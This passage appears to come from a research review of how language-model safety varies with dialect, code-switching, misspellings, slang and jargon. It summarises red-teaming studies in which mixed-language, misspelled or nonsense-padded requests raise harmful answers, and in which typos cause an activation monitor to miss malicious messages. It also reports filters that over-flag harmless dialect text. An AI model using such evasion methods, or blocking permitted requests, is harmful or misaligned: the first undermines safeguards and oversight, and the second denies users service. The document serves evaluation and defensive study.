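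In a small informal test, Qwen2.5-14B received almost identical alignment scores at baseline for questions in Standard American English and African American English. Those questions were mostly innocuous too, such as how to make money quickly without much effort, so the two experiments do not really conflict. Neither shows whether a model that refuses a harmful request in standard English would also refuse it in African American English.

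Models could lose some protection in African American English. Haq and Saldías cite research which found that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and other work which found that reward models, which score replies during training, are about 4% less accurate on it. But these findings concern training, and a model might still recognise harm in the dialect from its similarity to standard English. The results for Nigerian Pidgin, where two of the three models compared earlier gave their most harmful answers, are more direct evidence of risk in an English-related variety.

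### Filters that miss harm and flag harmless dialect

Many AI services also use a separate filter to check a request before the main model acts on it. A filter can fail dialect speakers by missing harmful requests or by blocking harmless ones. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured both kinds of error for text-to-image systems. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five dialects.

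The table compares OpenAI's moderation filter with NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier. Similarity measures how close the harmful dialect prompts were to the originals, using a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. Identical prompts score 1.

| Variety | Similarity | Harmful prompts caught (OpenAI) | Harmless prompts flagged (NSFW-T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 1 | 30.0% | 15.6% |
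| Indian English | 0.97 | 29.8% | 15.7% |
| Singlish | 0.90 | 28.5% | 21.3% |
| Chicano English | 0.90 | 28.2% | 43.8% |
| African American English | 0.81 | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| Jamaican English | 0.70 | 25.4% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in almost every dialect than in standard English, and it missed more the less similar the dialect was. It almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect. By contrast, NSFW-T flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. Its false alarms did not track how similar a dialect was to standard English, since Jamaican English had the fewest.

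A third filter, LatentGuard, caught 52% of the harmful prompts in African American English, compared with 37% in standard English. Catching a harmful prompt is the right decision, though Kim and colleagues count this difference as over-flagging. LatentGuard's false alarms on harmless prompts also doubled, from 3.8% in standard English to 8.1% in the dialect.

To test whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions. The errors hardly changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so its false alarms must depend on specific dialect features. The result is less clear for OpenAI's filter. In Jamaican English, its detection fell by 4.6 points, but the matched typing errors alone reduced it by 2.8. In African American English, typing errors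 accounted for 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost.

Kim and colleagues also argue that filters are not reacting to unfamiliar grammar in general, because Indian English changed the results little. But the harmful prompts in Indian English barely differed from the originals (a similarity of 0.97), so they are a weak test of how filters handle unfamiliar grammar.

OpenAI's filter also missed more harmful prompts in dialects of other languages. Its detection of harmful prompts fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian. False alarms did not change significantly in either language. The drop for Bavarian, a major regional variety of German, was larger than for any of the English dialects, even though German has a great deal of training text.

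The image generator, an early version of Stable Diffusion, produced about equally harmful pictures from standard and dialect prompts, but OpenAI's filter recognised slightly fewer dialect prompts than standard ones as harmful. This gap between acting on a prompt and recognising its harm is what partial comprehension refers to, although here it is between two separate systems rather than within one model.

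Some protections applied during image generation also affected harmless prompts more when they were written in dialect. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the user's text, moved 20% of images from harmless standard-English prompts noticeably away from the request, compared with 40% to 50% for the dialects. The measure cannot distinguish censorship from an ordinary loss of image quality. Safe Latent Diffusion, which guides the image instead of the text, showed no such increase.

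The researchers traced the false alarms to training data. When they trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false alarm rate differed between standard English and the dialects by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the gap almost disappeared. This result probably makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so a classifier could do well by learning to tell the collections apart. The same model had also written all the dialect text. The retrained classifiers missed almost no more harm in dialect than in standard English, so the experiment does not explain the failures of OpenAI's filter.

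None of the dialect prompts came from native speakers, and machine-written dialect can be a caricature. The African American English version of one harmless prompt about a skateboarder added "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Prompts from real speakers might set off fewer false alarms, or different ones. But earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite also found that moderation systems disproportionately flag African American English as offensive, so the bias is not limited to machine-written text.

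A filter's high average score can also hide weaker performance on one dialect. Zaghouani and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe Arabic prompts. Its overall F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.95, but it scored 0.85 on Moroccan and at least 0.95 on every other variety. At naming the type of harm, it scored 0.69 on Moroccan and 0.92 on Egyptian. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too little North African Arabic in pretraining. That doesn't explain why it scored 0.95 on the first task for Algerian, another North African dialect, with fewer than half as many examples as Moroccan.

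Differences between the prompts partly explain the scores. In the Algerian and Palestinian data, every safe prompt is about adult content and every unsafe prompt is about something else, so a classifier can label them all correctly by topic alone. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that the classifier can recognise harmful intent in those dialects. The safe Moroccan prompts are about self-harm, harassment and harming others, as are many of the unsafe ones, so the classifier has to work out the intent. Moroccan still scored well below Syrian and standard Arabic, which also have safe and unsafe prompts on the same topics, so topic probably doesn't explain all of its disadvantage.

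Singapore has built filters for its own variety of English, Singlish. *LionGuard* (2024) gives examples of Singlish posts on which its classifier and three general-purpose filters disagreed. LionGuard's classifier caught a hateful post that used a local term of abuse for Indian immigrants, which all three general filters missed, and a sexual post full of local abbreviations, which two of them missed. But it missed a post that insulted immigrants with an ordinary English word, "leeches", and two of the general filters caught that post. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each filter fails.

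A later version, *LionGuard 2* (2025), scored higher on F1 than commercial and open-source filters across 17 datasets, including general English and text from Singapore. A specialised filter can therefore learn local usage without becoming worse overall. But F1 combines missed harm and false alarms, so a higher score does not guarantee that the filter blocks fewer harmless Singlish posts.

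## Sentences that mix languages

A sentence that mixes two languages may contain only words the model knows, whereas a dialect may include words or spellings that are new to it. A model that reads English and Spanish well can probably follow "How can I get into my ex's email sin que ella se entere?", and it might refuse the same request in either language alone. But its safety training probably contained few harmful requests that combine the two. If models understand mixed-language requests as well as those in a single language but refuse them less often, the reason can't be a failure to understand.

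Researchers mix languages in very different ways. Bilingual speakers usually take the grammar from one language, which linguists call the matrix language, and insert words and phrases from the other. Some test sets imitate this, while others combine up to ten languages in a sentence that nobody would say. Ifebi and colleagues changed only the harmful phrase.

### Spoken requests in five European languages

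*SpeechJBB* used English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, all of which have plenty of training data. It translated 100 harmful requests and 100 related harmless ones, then used GPT-4o to combine the translations in pairs, taking 40% to 60% of the words from each language. A speaker of all five languages checked that the results were grammatical and the switches sounded natural. A synthetic voice read the requests to nine audio models, and GPT-4.1 sorted the replies. The table gives averages across the nine models.

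| | One language | English and another | Two non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Harmful requests: deflected | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful requests: answered harmfully | 16.39% | 17.01% | 20.92% |
| Harmless requests: refused | 24.6% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Harmless requests: deflected | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Harmless requests: carried out | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |

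Mixing English with another language increased harmful answers only slightly, within the margin of error. Mixing two non-English languages reduced refusals by about 12 points, while deflections rose by roughly 7 points and harmful answers by roughly 4.5. An answer counted as harmful if it helped with the request, even if it was not usable.

The increase of 4.5 points overstates the effect of mixing because the single-language average includes English, in which the models typically gave the fewest harmful answers, while the last column contains no English. The true increase is between 0.4 and 4.5 points. The low end assumes the models never gave a harmful answer in English, which would put the average for the other four languages at 20.5%, and the high end assumes English was no safer than the others. After the same correction, the share of harmless requests carried out still falls by at least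 8 points, so the evidence that mixing reduces comprehension is stronger than the evidence that it increases harmful answers.

Still, misunderstanding alone should have made harmful answers rarer, but they did not become rarer. Partial comprehension can explain this if mixing languages obscured the intent of a request but left its topic and task readable.

Partial comprehension isn't the only explanation, because usefulness and harm were measured on different requests. Mixing languages could make a model misread some requests and fail to trigger a refusal for others that it understands completely. Both averages would then change as they did, even if the model never partly understood a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out almost as many harmless requests when they mixed two non-English languages as when they used one (74% against 77%), yet its harmful answers rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. Voxtral,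 a model from Mistral, went from carrying out 96% of harmless requests to 69%, while its harmful answers rose only from 47% to 50%. Among the eight models whose harmful answers increased, the loss in usefulness did not correlate with the increase in harm. This doesn't rule out partial comprehension, which predicts a curve rather than a straight line.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from safety training rather than poor comprehension, partly because Voxtral gave the most harmful answers despite scoring 73% on spoken mathematics problems. But each of those problems was in a single language, so the score is evidence that Voxtral understands each language separately, and doesn't show whether it understands sentences that mix them.

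### The exception and the nonsense words

SALMoNN, an older open model, became safer when requests mixed two non-English languages. Compared with requests in one language, its harmful answers fell from 25% to 11% and its refusals rose from 72% to 84%. It scored 4 out of 100 at transcribing ordinary speech, while the other models scored between 63 and 98. This could be the low end of the predicted curve, where a model understands too little to give dangerous help. However, most of the lost harmful answers became refusals, not deflections, and SALMoNN refused 62% of harmless requests even in one language, so it may decline much of what it can't follow.

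In another experiment, the researchers added meaningless invented words to requests without removing any of the original words. As the invented words grew from nothing to half the length of the request, the average refusal rate fell from 76% to 63% and the rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 25%. The models seldom gave the invented words a harmful meaning, and more often replaced them with real words or treated them as noise.

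The nonsense words also raised harmful answers to single-language requests, from 16% to 24%, a larger increase than mixing produced. With these words added, the gap between single-language requests and those in two non-English languages narrowed from 4.5 points to 1.9. Nonsense words and mixing may therefore work in a similar way, by making a sentence unlike those in safety training. Lost meaning could also explain the results, because a model might misrecognize the real words in cluttered speech.

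The judging was least reliable for a mixture without English, the kind that matters most here. Two people checked 180 replies and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 88% for single languages but 77% for German mixed with Italian, the only non-English pair they checked. Most disagreements were about whether a reply deflected the request or gave a harmful answer, which is the distinction needed to tell misunderstanding from unsafe compliance. Correcting both conditions for the average error rates leaves the 4.5-point gap almost unchanged, but the gap could be smaller if errors in one direction were more common for mixed requests.

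### Up to ten languages in a sentence

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested mixtures much further from ordinary speech. They had GPT-4o combine translations of 315 harmful requests into sentences containing almost eight languages on average. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer in these mixtures, in English, and in Javanese, a language with little training text. The share the model understood is in brackets.

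| Model | English | Javanese | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% (94%) | 19% (68%) | 30% (65%) |
| GPT-4o | 14% (89%) | 21% (59%) | 26% (67%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% (95%) | 9% (62%) | 3% (80%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% (97%) | 29% (55%) | 34% (78%) |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20% (90%) | 41% (68%) | 47% (85%) |
| Mistral 7B | 18% (91%) | 37% (67%) | 43% (70%) |

In GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, harm is highest for the mixture, which they understood better than Javanese but worse than English. This suggests a peak at intermediate comprehension, although harm is only 5 or 6 points higher for the mixture than for Javanese in each model, which could be chance in any one of them. The comprehension score also has the circularity that Bin Safi criticised. GPT-4o assigned it by judging whether the reply was relevant, so a harmful answer on the right topic counted as understanding even if the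 model had missed the intent.

Claude 3 Sonnet gave very few harmful answers to the mixed-language requests. Yoo and colleagues suspect that its training data included the requests, because most of them came from a collection that its developer, Anthropic, had published.

A second set of mixtures, translated by language models instead of humans, gives better evidence about comprehension because it changes the wording but keeps the mixing. Five of the six models understood the second set better, and none gave harmful answers noticeably more often. For GPT-4o, comprehension rose from 67% to 87% and harmful answers fell from 26% to 23%. The researchers suggest that the human translators used more slang and indirect terms, which made the harm harder to recognise. That explanation fits partial comprehension, although Qwen's harmful answers fell from 47% to 41% with no change in its comprehension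 score.

They also found that harmful answers became more common as they added languages, especially those with little training text. Each added language makes a sentence harder to read, less like anything in safety training and less like real speech, so we can't tell from this trend which of these changes is responsible. Requests that mixed two languages got more harmful answers than single-language requests, but GPT-4o wrote those mixtures as well.

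### Mixtures closer to everyday use

Many people in Kazakhstan switch between Kazakh and Russian within a sentence. In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) took 500 harmful questions they had in both languages and wrote a mixed version of each, modelled on how people there talk. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
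| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| YandexGPT | 13.0% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Only Llama was clearly less safe on the mixture than on either language alone. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude on the mixture fell between their Kazakh and Russian rates, as would be expected if mixing the languages added no risk. YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, had its lowest rate on the mixture.

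Goloburda and colleagues suggest that YandexGPT may have understood the mixed questions poorly and given vague replies that looked safe. They suggest that Llama combined weak safety training in Kazakh with greater ability in Russian. Either explanation could be right, but they did not measure comprehension. Without that measurement, an account that can explain both a rise and a fall in unsafe replies can't be tested.

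GPT-4o's results are the closest thing to a comparison of natural and artificial mixing. The model gave harmful answers to the ten-language mixtures more often than to any of the single languages that Yoo and colleagues reported, but mixing Kazakh and Russian did not produce a similar increase. The studies used different requests, languages and definitions of harm, so this is only a hint that the number of languages, or the oddness of the sentences, matters more than switching itself.

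A model can also score high on safety because its confused replies are counted as safe. A volunteer project described in Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. In about 30% of the replies, the model was confused: it answered in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise or became incoherent. The model scored 96% when every reply without clear harm counted as safe, but it refused only 66% of the time. The results are preliminary, and the team does not know whether a more capable model would refuse or answer the requests that confused this one.

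People who mix English with South Asian languages often type everything in Latin letters, so the script changes as well as the language. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested six language models on Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. The models classified nearly half of the unsafe prompts as safe even in Bangla script, and romanization made both their classifications and replies worse. A program produced the romanized and mixed prompts, and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the difficulty may come from errors in the text.

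Writing mixed-language text in Latin letters does not always make it harder for models to understand. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) compared Latin and native scripts for English mixed with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, and found no consistent difference in how well models understood them. Its human raters sometimes judged the romanized sentences less natural, partly because romanized spelling has no fixed standard, but said they were much closer to how people write. A test set that removes the irregular spelling may therefore look better but represent real users less well.

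Written Urdu varies in the same way. According to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), it may appear in Nastaliq (its usual script), in Latin letters, mixed with English or in combinations of these, and a model may behave differently with each. A single safety score for Urdu could therefore hide a weakness in one form.

### Which words influence the reply

If mixing languages makes a model overlook the harm in a request, the harmful words should influence its reply less. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* by mixing English with ten other languages. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the content. Mixing raised the rate of harmful answers to questions about widely recognised harms from 9% to 68% in a small Phi model, from 28% to 49% in Llama 3.1 8B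 and from 18% to 72% in Mistral 7B.

These increases are far larger than those for speech or for Kazakh and Russian, and they are not all due to mixing. The mixed questions were compared only with English ones, so a question that is 60% Bengali may get a harmful answer because the model is less safe in Bengali. Every English rate for an individual language group matches a whole number of replies out of 74, but most of the mixed rates do not, so the two sets of rates may come from different numbers of prompts or attempts.

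The researchers estimated each word's influence with integrated gradients, a method that assigns parts of a model's output to parts of its input. When a model answered the English question safely but the mixed-language version harmfully, the harmful words usually had less influence in the mixed version. In one Hindi–English example, the score for the word meaning "damage" fell from 0.92 to 0.33. When both answers were safe or both were harmful, the scores changed little.

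This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores measure each word's influence on whatever the model wrote. A refusal and a harmful answer are different texts, and the same words may matter less to one than to the other, so the drop could be a result of the changed answer rather than its cause. A fairer test would measure how much each word pushes the model towards the same fixed refusal in both versions.

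Translating only some of the words tests the cause more directly. In Mistral, translating the two most toxic words of an English question into Bengali led to harmful answers 18% of the time, compared with 64% for questions mixed throughout and 20% for plain English. Translating less toxic words instead brought the rate much closer to that of full mixing. These results suggest that the model did not fail mainly because it could not read the harmful words, since translating those words did not increase harmful answers.

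Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the surrounding words help a model recognise harmful intent. A model that misses the most toxic word may also misunderstand what the question is about, and so be unable to give a harmful answer. In one of their examples, the model misread a translated word and described a different group of people. The high failure rates Ifebi and colleagues reported for this kind of change include such misreadings.

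Models can become less safe while staying on topic, at least when requests mix English and Hindi. *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) reports that mixing alone raised the share of harmful answers from 10% to 25% in GPT-4o mini and from 6% to 34% in Llama 3 8B, while at least 98% of the replies that were not refusals remained relevant. Relevance doesn't show whether the models detected the harmful intent.

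### Separating the explanations

Lost meaning explains the deflections and confused replies well. It probably also explains some of the harmful answers to ten-language mixtures, since clearer wording made those answers rarer. It explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's results less well, because that model became less safe with little loss of usefulness. An unfamiliar combination of familiar words seems a more likely cause in that case. Unnatural sentences may account for much of the effect in the artificial mixtures, but Llama's result in Kazakh and Russian suggests that mixing languages can also reduce safety in sentences written to sound natural.

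Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing four versions of the same request: one in each of the two languages, a mixture written by bilingual speakers, and a mixture with the same share of each language that switches where bilinguals would not. A separate test would check whether the model identifies the topic, task and intent of each version. Researchers would compare each mixture with its own two languages, not with English or an average over many languages.

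If lost meaning is the cause, the extra harmful answers should occur mainly when the model understands the task but misses the intent. They should also depend on which language the phrase revealing the intent is in, so each mixture needs a second version with that phrase in the other language. If the combination of languages is the cause, harmful answers should increase in the natural mixture even for requests whose intent the model recognizes in all versions. If unnatural sentences are the cause, harmful answers to those same requests should increase only in the mixture that switches languages in the wrong places.

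## Misspellings, slang and specialist terms

A model can also misread words in ordinary English. Misspellings, slang and jargon cause this in different ways.

Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common word such as "kitchen" is usually a single token, but the misspelling "kitchne" will probably reach the model as several fragments that seldom occur together, so the model has to work out the word from the rest of the sentence. Slang keeps the usual spelling but changes the meaning. Every word in "that concert was sick" is common, but a reader who knows only the usual sense of "sick" will think something went wrong. Jargon can be hard to understand even without misspellings or double meanings. The danger in "Can she take naproxen with her apixaban?" is clear only to someone who knows that apixaban prevents blood clots and that naproxen makes bleeding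 more likely.

If partial comprehension makes models unsafe, a typo should matter most when it is in the words that reveal the intent. Slang should be dangerous when a model interprets the harmful phrase as harmless but can still provide the requested help. With jargon, a model could understand the request perfectly and lack only the background knowledge needed to recognise the danger.

People also misspell words on purpose. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) mentions avoiding censorship, expressing group identity and writing in dialect as reasons. Accidental errors are a fairer test of the hypothesis, because the writer has not chosen which words to obscure.

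### The same requests in different styles

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a collection of unsafe requests, each with 20 rewritten versions. Six of these change the writing style. One turns the request into a question, and *PsychoSafe* (2026), which uses the same collection, lists the other five as slang, misspellings, technical terms, uncommon dialects and role play.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave all 20 versions to a range of models. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of requests each fulfilled.

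| Model | Original wording | Writing styles | Persuasion | Ciphers | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 |

On average, changing the writing style made little difference to the three commercial models and somewhat more to the small ones. Slang was an exception for GPT-5.5, whose rate of 26.1% was its worst across all 20 styles. Its rate on the other five writing styles averaged about 18%, close to its rate on the original wording, although a rise in one style could cancel a fall in another.

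After Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, extra safety training, it too fulfilled harmful requests most often when they were in slang (23.4%, compared with 19.0% for the original wording). Before the training, it had most often fulfilled requests that cited an authority (58.8%). The gap between slang and the original wording is small, and the rates for the original wording may come from slightly different test settings. GPT-5.5 probably understands most everyday slang, so its higher rate may have more to do with what its safety training covered than with misunderstanding, though the audit did not measure comprehension.

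The commercial models fulfilled far fewer requests in ciphers and translations than in altered English, as we would expect if text close to ordinary English is the most dangerous. But the scoring method makes this difference look larger than it is. A program decoded every reply to a cipher request as if it were written in that cipher, so a harmful answer in plain English would have turned into nonsense and counted as safe. For translated requests, the program translated only the first 3,000 characters of each reply.

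Persuasion had a much larger effect than style in every model in the table except GPT-5.5, even though persuasive requests use ordinary English. A reason to comply can evidently weaken safety more than unfamiliar wording does. This matters for jargon because technical wording may suggest the user has a good reason to ask.

### Ordinary typing errors

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. The paper tests how such errors affect Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. A light version of each prompt had about three altered characters, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or a missing full stop. A heavy version had a wrong letter in every second word, far more typos than a careless writer would normally make.

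Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each model's replies to the clean and misspelled versions and judged that the models had understood both as the same request in 94.6% of pairs. In 27 of the 294 pairs with a harmful request, the models refused one version but not the other. They refused only the misspelled version in 12 pairs and only the clean version in 15, so misspelling reduced the number of refusals by only three, or 1% of the 294 pairs.

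Most of the changes came from heavy misspelling. The paper reports rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen, or about 22 pairs in total. It describes these as changes towards answering, but only 15 pairs changed in that direction, so the rates probably cover both directions. If so, light misspelling changed about five of 147 decisions.

Because the changes went both ways, many of these requests were probably so borderline that almost any small edit could have changed the decision. The sample is too small to rule out a modest loss of safety, but it gives little reason to think ordinary typing errors are a serious weakness. David and colleagues describe a case of heavy misspelling in which Llama still understood a malicious request but no longer refused it. Safety training that didn't cover such unusual text seems a likelier cause than a misreading.

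Measurements inside the models may explain why a few errors have so little effect. A wrong letter rotated the activations at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees, more than the roughly 35 degrees between the activations for two different prompts at the end of the message. But the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The clean words after an error seem to limit its effect, and a message with an error in every second word has few clean stretches.

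Typing errors had a larger effect on a monitor that David and colleagues trained to detect malicious messages from Llama's activations at only the last token of each message. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the monitor caught 97.4% of malicious messages when they had no typing errors and 85.4% when they had about three, mostly near the end. Such a monitor can therefore miss a misspelled request that the model itself would still refuse.

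### How wording changes medical advice

Changes in wording can also cause harm when the user has asked for nothing dangerous. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Medium is the Message*, using about 200 patient messages. Some were questions paired with cancer records that GPT-4 had invented, and the rest were posts from a medical forum on Reddit. The researchers altered each message in nine ways that kept the medical facts, then had four models answer it: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine.

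The smaller Llama 3 model also labelled every answer, including its own, by whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or similar service. Advice can vary even when a message stays the same, so the researchers submitted the original messages again and subtracted that variation. The table gives the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column uses clinicians' judgements, which were available for most of the messages.

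| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Less care when the patient needed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamations and emphatic words | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedging words | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Typing errors made the advice less stable but did not clearly shift it towards less care. The 1.0-point increase in advice towards less care was not statistically significant, while the 1.8-point increase in wrongly reduced care was only just significant. Emphatic wording had the largest effect on every measure in the table. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that all nine changes raised suggestions to self-manage by 7 to 9 percent. In the paper, that range covers changes in advice in either direction, and the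 shift towards managing at home was smaller.

Failure to understand does not explain most of these results well. The emphatic messages contained words such as "wow" and "really", which are familiar to all of these models. Putting text in lower case removes almost no information, yet it led to more wrongly reduced care than typing errors did. The models may have used style to judge how serious the problem was or what kind of person was writing. Gourabathina and colleagues found that, in advice on whether to see a clinician, most of the changes led to more wrongly reduced care for women than for men.

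For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues asked 36 medical students to make the same decisions about 800 clinical texts. Changes of style and gender affected the students' decisions less than the models'. However, the students recommended managing at home more often than the models did, by about 37 percentage points on average. The models therefore started out more cautious, and a shift towards less care was not always a mistake. Both studies used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are several generations old, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models.

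### Familiar words with other meanings

A system trained mostly on one sense of a word may treat every use of the word as having that sense. "Queer" can be a slur or a word of pride, as in "we fought hard for queer rights". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes an earlier test in which four hate-speech detectors correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. The same detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many examples of it.

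The paper's own experiment tested five systems in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. Each system had to score hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing higher than harmless statements that looked hateful, such as a sentence quoting abuse to condemn it. The researchers compared the results with the accuracy of native speakers who had labelled the same cases.

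In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers set a low standard by labelling 55% of the harmless statements as hateful. The table shows the errors of the two larger guard models in four of the languages.

| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed |
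|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 1% | 26% | 9% |
| German | 65% | 6% | 31% | 16% |
| Arabic | 69% | 16% | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57% | 40% | 20% | 77% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. The paper concludes that the system both silences and fails to protect the same speakers most. The evidence for the failure to protect is stronger. PolyGuard over-flagged harmless text in every language, and the paper's own statistical test found that the rates varied between languages no more than chance would produce.

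The guard models flagged the fewest harmless statements in romanized Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), but they also missed the most hate in it, so a low rate of false alarms is not enough to show that they treat a language fairly. In nine of the languages, the larger guard models separated hateful from harmless statements much better than the small one did, but in Arabic and romanized Hindi they were still close to guessing.

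These tests are indirect evidence about slang, because they concern hate speech and only some of the cases depend on a word with two meanings. Developers also built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops tools for detecting harmful behaviour, the approach the paper favours, although they did not test the company's products.

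Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension of criminal slang directly in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*. They chose 100 hard-to-understand messages from cybercrime groups on Discord, a chat service. Three graduate students worked out the meanings using the full chat history, the web and a language model, and a security expert reviewed their interpretations. The researchers then asked two open models from OpenAI to explain the messages.

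The larger model fully explained 37 of the messages and partly explained 31. When it was also given the 20 messages before and after each one, it fully explained 58 and partly explained 23. The smaller model improved less, from 33 full explanations to 41. Both models did far better than the students, who, without outside help, explained about three messages when they saw only the message and five when they also saw its neighbours. This comparison may favour the models somewhat, because the students had used a language model to work out the reference meanings.

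Partial understanding was therefore common, but not always dangerous. When a code word also had an ordinary meaning, the models often interpreted it sensibly in that ordinary sense and missed the crime. They also misread abbreviations. One model took "djs", short for the department store David Jones, to mean discounts. A model that makes this kind of mistake misses the topic as well as the harm, so it is unlikely to give dangerous help. Okatsu and colleagues did not test slang that hides only the intent, nor did they test whether the models would refuse.

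People writing in Chinese also disguise words with similar-sounding characters or Latin spellings. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *CSSBench* that ten small models gave unsafe answers to 31% to 47% of harmful requests rewritten this way, but these totals do not separate the effect of the rewriting from the models' general weakness in Chinese.

### Recognising distress

Refusal is not always the safe response to slang. Someone who uses a euphemism for suicide may need support, and a model that takes the phrase literally could miss the danger. A model that takes "I'm dead" literally will be tiresome, since the writer may just be laughing at a joke.

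For *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) collected 1,897 Chinese prompts, many of them containing slang, emoji or altered spellings, and labelled most of them with the kind of response a model should give. Of the 147 labelled prompts about self-harm and violence, 40 called for a refusal, 31 for a supportive reply that directs the person to help, and 76 for an ordinary answer. A model that refused them all would be wrong on 107. The researchers have not yet tested any models on these prompts, so the collection does not show how often slang hides distress. One person wrote all the prompts, which may limit the range of slang.

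Some language that hurts young people seems harmless to adults. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to collect 5,092 remarks that the young people found toxic and adults had judged harmless. About two-thirds of the remarks came from existing public datasets, so the collection is not mainly youth slang. The young people tolerated more from friends and family than from strangers, but when a remark from someone close did hurt, they tended to rate it as a greater risk.

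Language models detected these remarks more accurately when they also received details such as the speaker's relationship to the young person, but those details sometimes led them to exaggerate the risk. Knowing more slang would solve only part of the problem, because the same words can be a joke from a friend but harassment from a stranger.

Models may also detect signs of distress but give them too little weight. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested requests related to eating disorders, including some in which the user disclosed having one. The models differed in how much this disclosure affected whether they refused, compared with how risky the request itself appeared. A model that failed to act on the disclosure may still have understood it.

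### Plain and professional wording

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) defines medical jargon as specialised terms that a person without medical training would probably not understand. A model trained on thousands of medical papers can still interpret such terms correctly. For a large model, "apixaban" may be no harder to interpret than "blood thinner". Failure to recognise a harmful request is more plausible in small models, or in narrow fields with little published text.

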